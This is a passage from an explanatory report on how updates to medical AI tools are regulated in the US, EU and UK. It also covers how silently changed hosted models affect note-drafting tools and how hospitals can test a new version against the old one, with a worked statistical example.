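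Few vendors use predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. To change any of the others, the vendor has to make a new submission or decide that the change doesn't need one.

A second count, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, covers radiology up to April 2026. It found 34 AI devices with plans, out of about 870 on the FDA's list. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025, so use is growing from a low base. For nine devices, the FDA's database did not match its published summary, and the researchers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

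Even the date of the first plan is unclear. Dabek and colleagues put it in the third quarter of 2023. But a June 2026 Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), gives February 2023 as the classification date for a type of imaging software defined partly by having a plan.

Hospitals learn what a plan allows mainly from the public summaries. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of the plans studied by Dabek and colleagues had a public list of changes, 83% described the protocol, and 74% explained how the vendor would tell users about an update. Of the plans that explained this, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 30% involved writing to customers directly. Few clinicians are likely to reread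 the instructions for a tool they use every day, so a vendor could follow its notification plan and still leave most users unaware of an update.

In the radiology study, the summaries' completeness scores averaged five out of eight and ranged from zero to eight. None of the summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or how much drift would prompt retraining. The full plans may well contain these details, since vendors can withhold trade secrets from the public version. But a hospital can't tell from the summary whether the vendor would notice that the tool was getting worse.

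### The rules in the EU and the UK

Two EU laws apply to an update, each with its own test. The test is whether the update is a significant change to the device under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and whether it is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act. A substantial modification is a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Either kind of change can lead to a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows that a product meets EU law. For most AI devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale.

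The AI Act makes an exception for changes that the vendor defined in advance and documented at the first assessment, much as the FDA does with a plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. It adds that the MDR has no direct equivalent to "substantial modification", and that the EU's guidance on significant changes covers only devices sold under older certificates. For other devices, notified bodies and the vendor's quality system are the main controls.

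A retrained model could therefore fall within the plan for the AI Act and still need assessment under the MDR. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, the paperwork and cost often lead vendors to sell a model that stays the same after release. The proposed reform would add predetermined change control plans to the MDR, but they would cover only changes that a vendor can foresee when it applies. Under the AI Act's original timetable, its rules don't apply to AI in medical devices until August 2027, so for now the MDR matters more to a vendor planning an update.

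In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published principles for plans to update medical AI. The principles call for vendors to define planned changes clearly and be able to verify them, but do not authorise any update. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (Ardic and Dinc, 2026) refers to specific guidance on such plans in the US, but to a wider programme of changes to software and AI regulation in the UK.

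These differences can affect which version a hospital runs. A vendor with an authorised US plan may release a retrained model there while hospitals in Europe wait for an assessment. A study of the American version would then provide little evidence about the version used in Berlin or Leeds.

### What these tests cannot show about one hospital

A vendor's test gives an average over the sites that supplied the cases. Suppose ten hospitals each supply the same number of collapsed lung cases, and the new version finds 92% of them at nine hospitals and 72% at the tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, and it passes. The tenth hospital has a serious problem, and a hospital outside the test can't tell from the average whether the new version would perform there as it did at the nine or at the tenth.

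Equipment is one reason for such differences. Ardic and Dinc note that results from CT tools can vary with the scanner's manufacturer and image reconstruction method, while results from heart ultrasound depend on the person doing the scan. A vendor can test the common scanners, but it cannot test every combination of machine, software version and local settings. Tests before release also cannot cover later scanner upgrades.

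A tool's positive predictive value falls where the disease is rarer. For the new version of Fibresolve, it was 59% in the study, where 28% of patients had the disease, but it would be about 29% in a clinic where only 10% had it. A doctor there who relied on the published figure would trust the tool's positive results too much.

Vendors can sometimes adapt a model to one site. In the FDA's ventilator example, the vendor retrains the software for particular hospitals and installs the new version only there. This addresses the local problem directly, but few other hospitals use that version, so the vendor has less experience to draw on if something goes wrong.

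### Whether a hospital can rely on the vendor

The vendor is better placed than any hospital to do most of this work. It knows what it changed and can design tests around the likely faults. It also has more cases. In a hospital that does 5,000 scans a year, a fault that affects one scan in 2,000 would appear two or three times a year and would look like bad luck. Across 200 such hospitals, it would appear about 500 times a year.

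The vendor also has a legal duty to follow its authorised plan. If it departs from the plan, its device will generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. Having hundreds of hospitals repeat the same basic tests would also be wasteful.

Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, wanted the FDA to rely on vendors much more. In October 2025, it backed a petition to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review if the vendor already had a clearance for a similar device. Vendors would still have had to accept other safeguards, including monitoring after release. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that the US faces a shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that regulation is holding back tools that could help. The petition went further than a change control plan because it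 covered new products as well as updates.

In April 2026, the FDA rejected arguments for a 510(k) exemption for radiology AI. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency had looked at all the devices it had cleared over several years in one category of detection or diagnosis software. It had put every submission on hold, in each case partly because of shortcomings in the performance tests or their results. Many of the vendors already had clearance for a similar device at the time.

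This is strong evidence against relying on a vendor's experience alone. A hold does not mean a device was dangerous, since the FDA may only have wanted a better account of the test. The agency was also defending its own role. Still, the reviewers kept finding gaps that the vendors had not closed. When a vendor updates a device under a plan, or decides a change is too small to submit, no outside reviewer looks at the results before release.

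The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice changes that made a tool less safe. The FDA disagreed. When a tool flags a possible cancer on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't know whether the flag is right without a biopsy. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA also worried about the limits of monitoring after release, which the petition had offered as a safeguard.

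Commercial interest is another reason for caution. A vendor that has spent a year on a new version wants to release it, and it chooses the test cases, the margin and often the wording of the release notes. Setting criteria in advance limits the influence of this interest but does not remove it, because the vendor also proposes the criteria. Under a plan, the FDA can at least reject a margin that is too generous. If the vendor decides that no submission is necessary, nobody outside the company has to agree to the margin.

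Even careful vendors may lack suitable data. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) opposed the petition partly because vendors have uneven access to real patients' data and train most imaging models only on old cases. A small company may have data from only a few large teaching hospitals, whose scanners and patients differ from those at a rural clinic.

Evidence from before the first release is often thin too. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of 1,357 authorised AI devices and found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, for only 2.5%. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, vendors ran 94% of these trials, and only 27% of the trials reported results for any subgroup. Most of the other devices had gone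 through some testing, often on stored cases. If nobody has shown that the original version helps patients, proof that an update is no worse is only modest reassurance.

A hospital can reasonably rely on the vendor for verification and a broad comparison of the new version with the old. It has much less reason to assume that the comparison holds for its own patients and equipment, especially if the release notes give a single overall figure. The vendor could easily help by publishing its results for each scanner model and patient group, with the number of cases in each. A hospital could then see whether the vendor had tested the new version on its type of scanner.

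## Software outside device rules and models updated by a third party

The FDA's rules on updates apply only to tools that are legally medical devices, and they largely assume that the vendor makes the changes. Much of the AI in hospitals doesn't fit this description. The FDA does not regulate some decision support software as a device, and many tools that draft clinical notes may also fall outside its rules. A tool built on another company's foundation model can change whenever that company changes the model, whether or not the tool is a device.

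### Decision support that the FDA does not review

In 2016, Congress removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The law firms behind Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a client note by Hooper Lundy set out the conditions. To be exempt, software must meet all four:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
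- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The first condition keeps image-reading tools under FDA review. The others are more open to interpretation, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets them. Previously, exempt software had to offer a list of options. The main relaxation is that the FDA will now exercise "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).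 Such software may still legally be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements.

The Docnotes blog post *clinical decision support* (2026) gives examples from the guidance. Drug interaction checks, lists of possible diagnoses and calculators of long-term risk can be exempt from device rules, but software that detects sepsis, stroke or another acute condition from real-time data cannot.

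Two prediction models in the same record system can have different legal status. A model that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease may be exempt from device rules if it shows the doctor what the estimate is based on. A model that watches ward patients for sepsis is a device under FDA guidance, but the FDA may not have reviewed a given product. Hospitals should ask the vendor of any model that flags acute illness for its FDA authorisation or, if there is none, for the legal reasoning behind not having one.

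An update can also end a tool's exemption from device rules. Suppose the vendor of the heart disease calculator connects it to bedside monitors and adds a warning that a patient may be having a heart attack. The new function uses real-time signals to detect an acute condition, so it no longer fits the exemption. But the vendor makes that judgement first, and if it wrongly decides the tool is still exempt, it will not send the FDA anything to review.

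There are good reasons for an exemption. Doctors have long used reference books and simple calculators, and a vendor that finds an error in a drug interaction list should correct it that day. Covington reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought even its conditions went beyond the law and held back useful software.

However, the fourth condition offers little protection against a bad update, because it relies on doctors reviewing one patient at a time. Suppose a vendor retrains an exempt model that predicts readmission, and the new version underestimates the risk for patients who speak little English. Each score still comes with sensible reasons, such as two recent admissions and kidney disease, so a doctor can review them and find nothing wrong.

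### Where note drafters stand

Software that only drafts a record of a consultation makes no recommendation, so it may not be a medical device. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), from the health law firm Hall Render, lists clinical documentation among the uses that may fall outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Chen (2026) reports in a guide for device companies that the January guidance includes new examples of documentation tools.

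Whether software falls outside device rules depends on what it does, and vendors keep adding functions. If an update lets a note-drafting tool suggest a diagnosis or a prescription, the vendor has to judge the new function against the four conditions. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Many companies are keeping to administrative work until the FDA explains what it will require of devices.

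A government spokesperson told the same outlet that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI device. Innolitics, a firm that helps companies build medical software and get it cleared, disputes this in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It cites UpDoc, a product with a language-model function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. Either way, almost all the generative AI in American hospitals has reached patients without the FDA's authorisation.

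### What record-system vendors must disclose

A different federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has set rules for prediction models in record systems. It runs a certification programme for health record software. Vendors can choose whether to take part, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes.

Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, known as source attributes or a "model card". The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems. The card covers the tool's developer and funding, its intended use, training data and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule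 Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary by a health technology association, the card also lists uses that are out of scope. A hospital could compare the card with an earlier copy to see whether the vendor has changed its description of the training data or the tool's performance.

ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the duty covers any predictive tool the developer supplies as part of its certified product, even if another company built the tool. The duty does not cover a model that the hospital builds or buys separately.

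The ONC has now removed this requirement. The HTI-5 rule, finalised on October 26, 2026, cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The ONC had proposed cutting 34 and decided to keep many of those, but it still removed the model card. The main changes take effect on December 28, 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Vendors still have to provide the cards until then.

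Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that vendors will no longer have to display the source attributes or keep them up to date. Certification will also no longer require vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools, a requirement that had included watching for drift. The $1.55 billion in the headline is the estimated saving from the whole rule, and removing the model card requirement is one part of that rule.

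According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the ONC had three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is probably true, but bedside clinicians were never the only readers of the cards. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the cards mainly served the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. For example, a description of the training data can help a safety committee investigate a sudden rise in flags, even if it is of little use to a nurse on a night shift.

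The third reason is weaker because many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's device review. Nonalgorithmic notes that the discrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for those tools. A hospital can't expect that rule to reveal an update that makes a model less accurate for everyone.

Still, the vendor wrote the model card and could keep it accurate without a regulator examining each new version. A vendor could have retrained a model, updated the card honestly and released a worse version. Hospitals are losing information that would have helped them ask questions, but they can get it back by contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

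### How a hosted model can change without a release

The second route involves a hosted foundation model, which runs on the servers of the company that made it or of a cloud company. A note drafter, for example, turns the recorded consultation into text and sends it over the internet with the vendor's prompt and the name of the model that should answer. The model writes the draft, and the tool displays it to the clinician.

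If a vendor's software requests a model by a general name that always refers to the latest version, the model company can switch the software to new weights overnight. The software's version number stays the same because the vendor has released nothing. The vendor and the hospital may not notice the change until the notes start to look different.

The model company can also change parts of the system other than the weights, such as its hidden instructions or content filters. A stricter filter might cause the model to leave a patient's overdose out of the note. A new output format might put the list of medicines under a heading that the record system doesn't import.

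Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, describe monitoring and liability arrangements as immature for models that are "updated silently by vendors". They make this remark in passing in a review of diabetes research, and do not measure how often such updates happen.

A vendor might reply, often correctly, that newer models are better on average. The same review reports that Google's Med-PaLM answered 67.6% of a set of medical exam questions correctly and its successor, Med-PaLM 2, answered 86.5%. But Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan warn that the questions may have been in such models' training data, and that a high exam score does not show that a model can advise a particular patient.

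An average can also hide new mistakes. Suppose the old model answers 86 of 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 90. The new model may have corrected ten of the old errors and made six new ones. If those six all involve children's doses, a children's hospital is worse off after the update. A vendor may also have spent months adjusting its prompt to suit the old model, and the new model may respond to that prompt differently.

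### Version pinning and retirement dates

The usual protection is version pinning, in which the vendor's software requests one exact version of the model and the model company promises not to change that version's weights. The vendor can then test a newer model alongside the pinned one and release it as an ordinary update, with a new version number and a notice to hospitals. Innolitics advises vendors to negotiate pinning and notice of changes with their model company.

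Pinning may cover only the weights, so the vendor needs to ask whether the filters and hidden instructions can still change. A pinned model will still vary its wording from one draft to the next, and it will keep its existing faults.

Pinning also works only until the model company retires the pinned version. After that, the vendor's requests may fail or go to a newer model, depending on the service. The vendor then has to move to another model whether or not it has finished testing.

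Suppose the model company gives 90 days' notice and the vendor needs 50 days to test the replacement and adjust its prompt. Hospitals then have 40 days to run their own tests. If the vendor waits a month before starting, hospitals have only 10. A hospital that finds a problem after the switch can't go back to the old version of the tool, because that version depended on a model that no longer exists.

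A vendor can avoid forced changes by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. Those weights stay the same until the vendor replaces them. But the vendor has to run and secure the model itself, and the model may be less capable than the best hosted ones.

### Notice through two contracts

Notice of a model change usually has to pass through two contracts, first from the model company to the vendor and then from the vendor to the hospital. Hall Render advises companies that depend on another company's model to check their terms on versions, notice of updates, audit rights, incidents and contingency plans. A hospital that has no contract with the model company benefits from these terms only if the vendor passes them on.

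A hospital's contract could require the vendor to state which model and version the tool uses, and to treat a change of model as an update even if the vendor's own code stays the same. It could also set a minimum notice period. The vendor cannot reliably promise more notice than it receives, so a hospital should ask how much notice the model company has agreed to give the vendor.

These terms matter most for note drafters. If a note drafter isn't a device and uses a hosted model, the model company can change how the drafter writes notes without any device regulator examining the change. The contract may be the only thing that requires anyone to tell the hospital.

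### Testing the model on a schedule

Notice from the model company works only if the company recognises a change as important and reports it. A vendor can check for itself by regularly running the same test cases through the live tool. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to catch unexpected model changes by a cloud company.

Regular tests also fill a gap in US quality rules. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that these rules require a vendor to verify a released product again after making a design change. A generative AI tool's performance may drift without any distinct change by the vendor, in which case the rules don't prompt a new test. Tests on a fixed schedule happen even if nobody has noticed a change.

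For a tool that drafts consultation notes, the vendor could prepare 200 practice consultations and have clinicians list ten facts that the note for each one must contain, 2,000 in all. The tool would draft the notes every night, and the vendor would count the missing facts.

Suppose the tool normally omits 2% of the facts, or about 40 a night. If the omissions are independent, the nightly count will usually fall between 28 and 52. A model change that doubles the omissions to 80 will be obvious the next morning. A rise from 40 to 46 won't stand out on any single night, but it will show in the monthly average.

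Checking 2,000 facts by hand every night would take too long, so Innolitics proposes using a second language model as a grader. Experts would audit a sample of its grades, and it would have to agree with them more than 95% of the time. That figure may be too low for this example. A grader that was wrong about 5% of the facts would make around 100 errors a night, more than the 40 omissions it was meant to find. If the grader stayed the same, those errors might cancel out when comparing one night with another, but the nightly count would still be a poor measure of how many facts were missing.

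The grader also needs to run on a different model from the tool. If both use the same hosted model, one change to it could affect both the notes and the grades, and the vendor might not notice.

Nightly tests can only find faults that the practice consultations expose. If none of the consultations involves an interpreter, a new model could start confusing the interpreter's words with the patient's and still pass every night. Innolitics suggests generating artificial test cases that resemble each site's work, which would help if their designers knew what made that site unusual. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells such services, but the basic method is sound and fairly cheap.

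### What the FDA is considering

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, even in draft form. The FDA states that it is not proposing a policy change, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19.

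The FDA's starting point is that the maker must evaluate the finished device. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA as saying the test would cover the "final user-facing device" and not "the foundation model standing alone". This makes sense because the same model can behave very differently in two products. One vendor might prompt it to list every medicine mentioned, while another might prompt it to write a three-line summary. A good score for the model alone would not show whether either product was safe.

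This principle makes the vendor responsible for testing a model it did not build and may know little about. The FDA therefore asks how vendors should detect and respond to another company's updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that possible mechanisms include contracts and technical controls. Pinning and scheduled tests seem to be technical controls.

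The FDA is also considering how much control it should have over changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range, from least to most strict, from the vendor documenting a change in its own quality system to the vendor needing the FDA's authorisation before making it. Between these, a predetermined change control plan could cover some expected changes.

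Each option has a problem when another company controls the model. If vendors only document changes internally, no outsider sees the test results. Getting authorisation first may take longer than the model company's timetable leaves for it. If a model will be retired in 90 days and the review takes longer, the vendor would have to withdraw its tool or switch to a model that the FDA had not authorised.

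A change control plan has to describe changes in advance, and Hall Render points out that this is difficult for generative AI. A vendor can't describe a model that another company hasn't built yet, but it could specify the tests that any replacement must pass. The FDA raises a similar idea, in which the vendor would use test results from before the first release as a baseline and repeat the same tests after a change. This would be more practical than predicting the next model, but it would mean approving a replacement that neither the vendor nor the FDA had seen.

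The FDA suggests voluntary "master files" to help vendors and reviewers learn more about the underlying model. A model company would send the FDA confidential information, and vendors could refer to it in their own applications with the company's permission. In MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to the files the FDA already uses for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules can tell the FDA what is in them without revealing its recipe to the drug company that buys them.

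According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's training data, known failures and safety filters, and what the company promises about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the vendor would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective.

Master files could save a lot of repeated work if many vendors use the same model. But the FDA acknowledges that model companies have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A file would also go out of date when the model changed, unless the company updated it. And because the file is confidential, a hospital could not read it.

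The most disputed proposal is that the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before release measures one version of a model at one moment. That argument is particularly strong for a hosted model, which may have changed by the time the study is published. But tests after release would find some faults only once patients had been exposed to them. Lenz doubts that the FDA would do this, because earlier guidance allowed a similar trade for other devices and the agency has been reluctant to make it.

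None of this is likely to become policy soon. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions on individual products, and Covington dates the first change control plans to 2020.

Even final guidance would apply only to devices. Covington points out that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, so the legal status of AI tools that draft notes remains unclear.

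## What the hospital tests before switching to a new version

An acceptance test is the hospital's own test of a new version before clinicians use it on patients. The vendor may have shown that an update works on average across many sites, but the hospital needs to know whether the update works with its own scans and settings. To test it in time, the hospital needs notice of the update and a way to delay it.

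A hypothetical radiology service reads 1,000 head scans a week, 20 of which show a brain bleed. Radiologists read every scan, and an AI tool that looks for bleeds moves the scans it flags to the front of the queue. The tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so in a typical week it flags 18 of the 20 bleeds and 49 of the 980 other scans, 67 in all.

The vendor then releases an update that cuts sensitivity to 80% and leaves specificity unchanged. The new version would flag 16 bleeds a week, so two more patients with bleeds would wait in the ordinary queue each week, or about 100 a year. The vendor describes the update as an improvement in the release notes, and the service has to discover the problem itself.

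It could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | What they need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Record the current version | IT staff and medical physicist | Which version, settings and scanners the service uses now |
| Read the release notes | IT staff and the radiologist in charge of the tool | What the vendor changed and tested, and which settings may reset |
| Reassess the risk | Clinical safety officer | How a fault could harm patients, and how much testing the update needs |
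| Check that the software runs | IT staff | Whether scans reach the tool and results come back correctly |
| Run both versions on the reference set | Medical physicist and radiologists | Whether the new version is less accurate |
| Run the new version in shadow mode | IT staff and radiologists | How it copes with live scans |
| Sign off | Radiologist in charge, advised by the clinical safety officer | Whether to accept, adjust or refuse the update |
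| Keep a rollback | IT staff | Whether the old version still works if the service needs it again |

Job titles vary, and in a small hospital one person may do several of these jobs. Mahadevaiah and colleagues recommend a steering committee of clinicians, administrators and IT experts, and list a written procedure for updates among the committee's top priorities.

### Recording the version in use

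For some tools, British law already requires part of this record. *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* apply in England, Wales and Scotland. They class software as equipment if it directly helps staff to interpret the result of an X-ray or another exposure to ionising radiation. The hospital must therefore list the software in its equipment inventory, with five pieces of information:

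- the name of the software company
- the brand name
- the current version
- the year of the original installation
- the year the current version went into clinical use

Inspectors can ask to see the inventory, according to the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*. The Care Quality Commission carries out these inspections in England.

The rule covers tools that read X-rays, mammograms and CT scans. It doesn't cover sepsis scores, note drafters, or tools for ultrasound and MRI, which use no ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that departments list their other AI medical devices as well.

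Even for a CT tool, the five entries are too few to support an acceptance test. They leave out the threshold, the rules for which scans the tool receives, and the software on the scanners. The inventory also doesn't have to show earlier versions, so a service that overwrites the entry at each update loses the history it would need to investigate an old case. A fuller log would give the exact date of each change and the settings before and after it. For a tool that drafts notes, it would also include the prompt and the foundation model's version.

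### Reading the release notes

The most detailed advice on this step comes from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of American healthcare organisations and companies that advises the government on threats to the sector. The guide suggests that contracts require at least 30 days' notice of an ordinary update and 72 hours' notice of an urgent security patch. The release notes should describe how the update affects default settings and connected systems, disclose known risks, and come with evidence of the vendor's tests. The vendor should also name someone who can answer questions.

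According to the guide, major updates from some vendors return a customer's settings to the vendor's defaults, including settings that control AI features. The example service might have lowered the tool's threshold from 0.50 to 0.35 because the tool was missing small bleeds. An update that restored 0.50 would then bring back the problem, even if the model had not changed. Staff can catch this by recording the settings before installation and comparing them afterward.

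The council wants hospitals to check settings after every update. It also advises them to plan for the gap between installing the software and restoring the right settings. The example service could install updates at a quiet hour and ignore the tool's flags until someone confirms the threshold.

The council is less demanding about testing accuracy. If a tool is simple and a failure would do little harm, it accepts that the vendor's own tests may be enough for the hospital to approve an update. That seems reasonable for a tool that suggests appointment times, but those tests would be a poor basis for accepting a new model that sets the order in which a radiologist reads head scans.

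### Reassessing the risk under the English standards

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. DCB0129 requires vendors to manage clinical risks in proportion to their seriousness, keep safety documents, and have an appointed clinical safety officer throughout development. DCB0160 requires hospitals and other organisations that use the vendors' products to assess and manage the risks of putting them into use.

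The vendor's clinical safety case report sets out the risks the vendor found, how it controlled them, and any controls it has passed on for the hospital to put in place. NHS organisations have the right to request this report, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*.

For the head-scan tool, one such control might be that a radiologist reads every unflagged scan within four hours. When the update arrives, the hospital's clinical safety officer checks whether this still happens. If the weekend queue has grown to 12 hours, a missed bleed is more dangerous than when the hospital first approved the tool. The officer doesn't yet know that sensitivity has fallen, but the new model could miss bleeds that the old one found. That is an obvious hazard to record, and the officer can insist on an accuracy test before the switch.

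The MHRA, the UK regulator, says in *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption* that hospitals may need to re-evaluate clinical safety after a significant change to a device or its surroundings. It also asks hospitals to tell the vendor about their own changes. For instance, the vendor needs to test an AI tool on a new operating system before the hospital updates to it.

Official sources disagree about how binding DCB0160 is. The MHRA page, last reviewed in January 2023, says hospitals must comply. NHS England says health bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, which is a weaker duty to take them into account. NHS England is probably the better guide because its explanation is newer and deals directly with the legislation. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow for a duty to comply, which can extend to IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers in future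 versions of the standards.

The current versions of the standards date from 2018. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with vendors, care providers and safety officers. Participants wanted the standards to remain mandatory, but they found gaps in the coverage of AI and of monitoring after installation, and thought the arrangements for checking compliance were too weak. A consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

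The standards usefully give hospitals a process and a responsible person. But a hospital could follow that process, fill in its list of hazards and still accept an update based only on the vendor's figures.

### Why a working installation is not enough

IT staff usually try the new version first, ideally on a test system that copies the live one. They check that scans arrive complete, that only authorised staff have access, and that the security controls and activity logs work. They also check that results return to the right patient's record, because a correct result in the wrong record could do serious harm.

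The logs don't show whether the results are right. In the example, the new version returns a result for all 1,000 scans, on time and under the correct names, but misses four bleeds instead of two. Those four results look the same in the logs as correct negative ones. Someone has to compare the tool's results with the patients' actual diagnoses, and IT staff have neither the diagnoses nor the training to do it.

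The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists clinical validation separately from technical and security tests. Mahadevaiah and colleagues assign the technical tests to technology staff and the clinical ones to a representative group of users. Both groups are needed for one of their tests, in which staff deliberately give the tool incomplete or incorrect data and see what it does. If half the images in a head scan are missing, for example, the tool should report an error. An answer of "no bleed" would be dangerous, and a clinician would recognise that sooner than an engineer.

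The *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* recommends that staff designated by the employer test equipment before clinical use, and says that people acting only as the vendor's service engineers should not do this. British hospitals must also involve a medical physics expert in acceptance testing of equipment, and equipment now includes software that helps to interpret images.

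### Comparing both versions on a reference set

For the accuracy test, Mahadevaiah and colleagues recommend using a small, fixed and representative sample of real cases and comparing the results with the accuracy the vendor claims. For an update, comparing the new version with the one in use is more informative, because the hospital has to choose between them.

The example service has a reference set that includes 200 scans with a confirmed bleed. It runs both versions on all of them:

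| | New version finds the bleed | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the bleed | 154 | 26 | 180 |
| Old version misses it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The old version finds 180 bleeds and the new one 160. The service can use McNemar's test, which is designed for two methods tried on the same cases, to judge whether this difference could be due to chance. The 154 bleeds that both versions found and the 14 that both missed don't show which version is better, so the test uses only the 32 scans on which they disagree. If the versions were equally good, each should have found about 16 bleeds that the other missed, but the old version found 26 and the new one 6.

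The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides it by their sum:

(26 − 6)² ÷ (26 + 6) = 400 ÷ 32 = 12.5

A result of 12.5 corresponds to a p-value below 0.001. If the two versions were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests. The service can be confident that the new version is worse at finding bleeds in cases like these.

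Using the same scans for both versions makes the test more powerful. If the service had tried the old version on 200 patients and the new one on 200 others, the same results of 90% and 80% would have given a p-value of about 0.005, and some of the difference might have come from one group having bleeds that were harder to see.

The measured fall is ten percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, from about 5 to 15 points, gives a plausible range for the size of the loss, which the p-value doesn't. For the service, that range means one to three extra missed bleeds a week.

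A high p-value doesn't prove that an update is safe either, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. The service should decide beforehand how much loss it would tolerate, as a vendor does with a non-inferiority margin. Suppose the limit is five points and, in a test on 200 known bleeds, a different update catches 10 that the old version misses and misses 10 that the old version catches. The confidence interval runs from about 4.4 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the update passes because the interval excludes a five-point loss. With far fewer known bleeds, even an equal split might not rule out a loss that large.

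The set also needs scans without a bleed. Suppose it has 400, and each version wrongly flags 20 of them. Specificity is then 95% for both, which helps explain why sensitivity fell. If the update had only raised the threshold, false flags would normally have fallen too. They didn't, so the model itself has probably changed, and lowering the threshold to catch the missed bleeds would also produce more false flags.

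The positive predictive value on the test set would mislead the service, because bleeds are much rarer in daily use. On the test set, 90% of the old version's flags are right, compared with 27% in a typical week. Yousef and colleagues give the same warning about pathology test sets with extra positive cases.

The choice of cases can also favour the old version. If radiologists found many of the 200 bleeds because the old version flagged them, that version will do well on those scans. Bleeds that both the radiologists and the old version missed will be absent, so the test can't show whether the new version would find them. The service can reduce this bias by including cases from before it had the tool, and bleeds that were found later through a repeat scan or the patient's progress. The Royal College of Radiologists similarly prefers pathology results or final outcomes to the radiologist's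 report as the standard for an audit.

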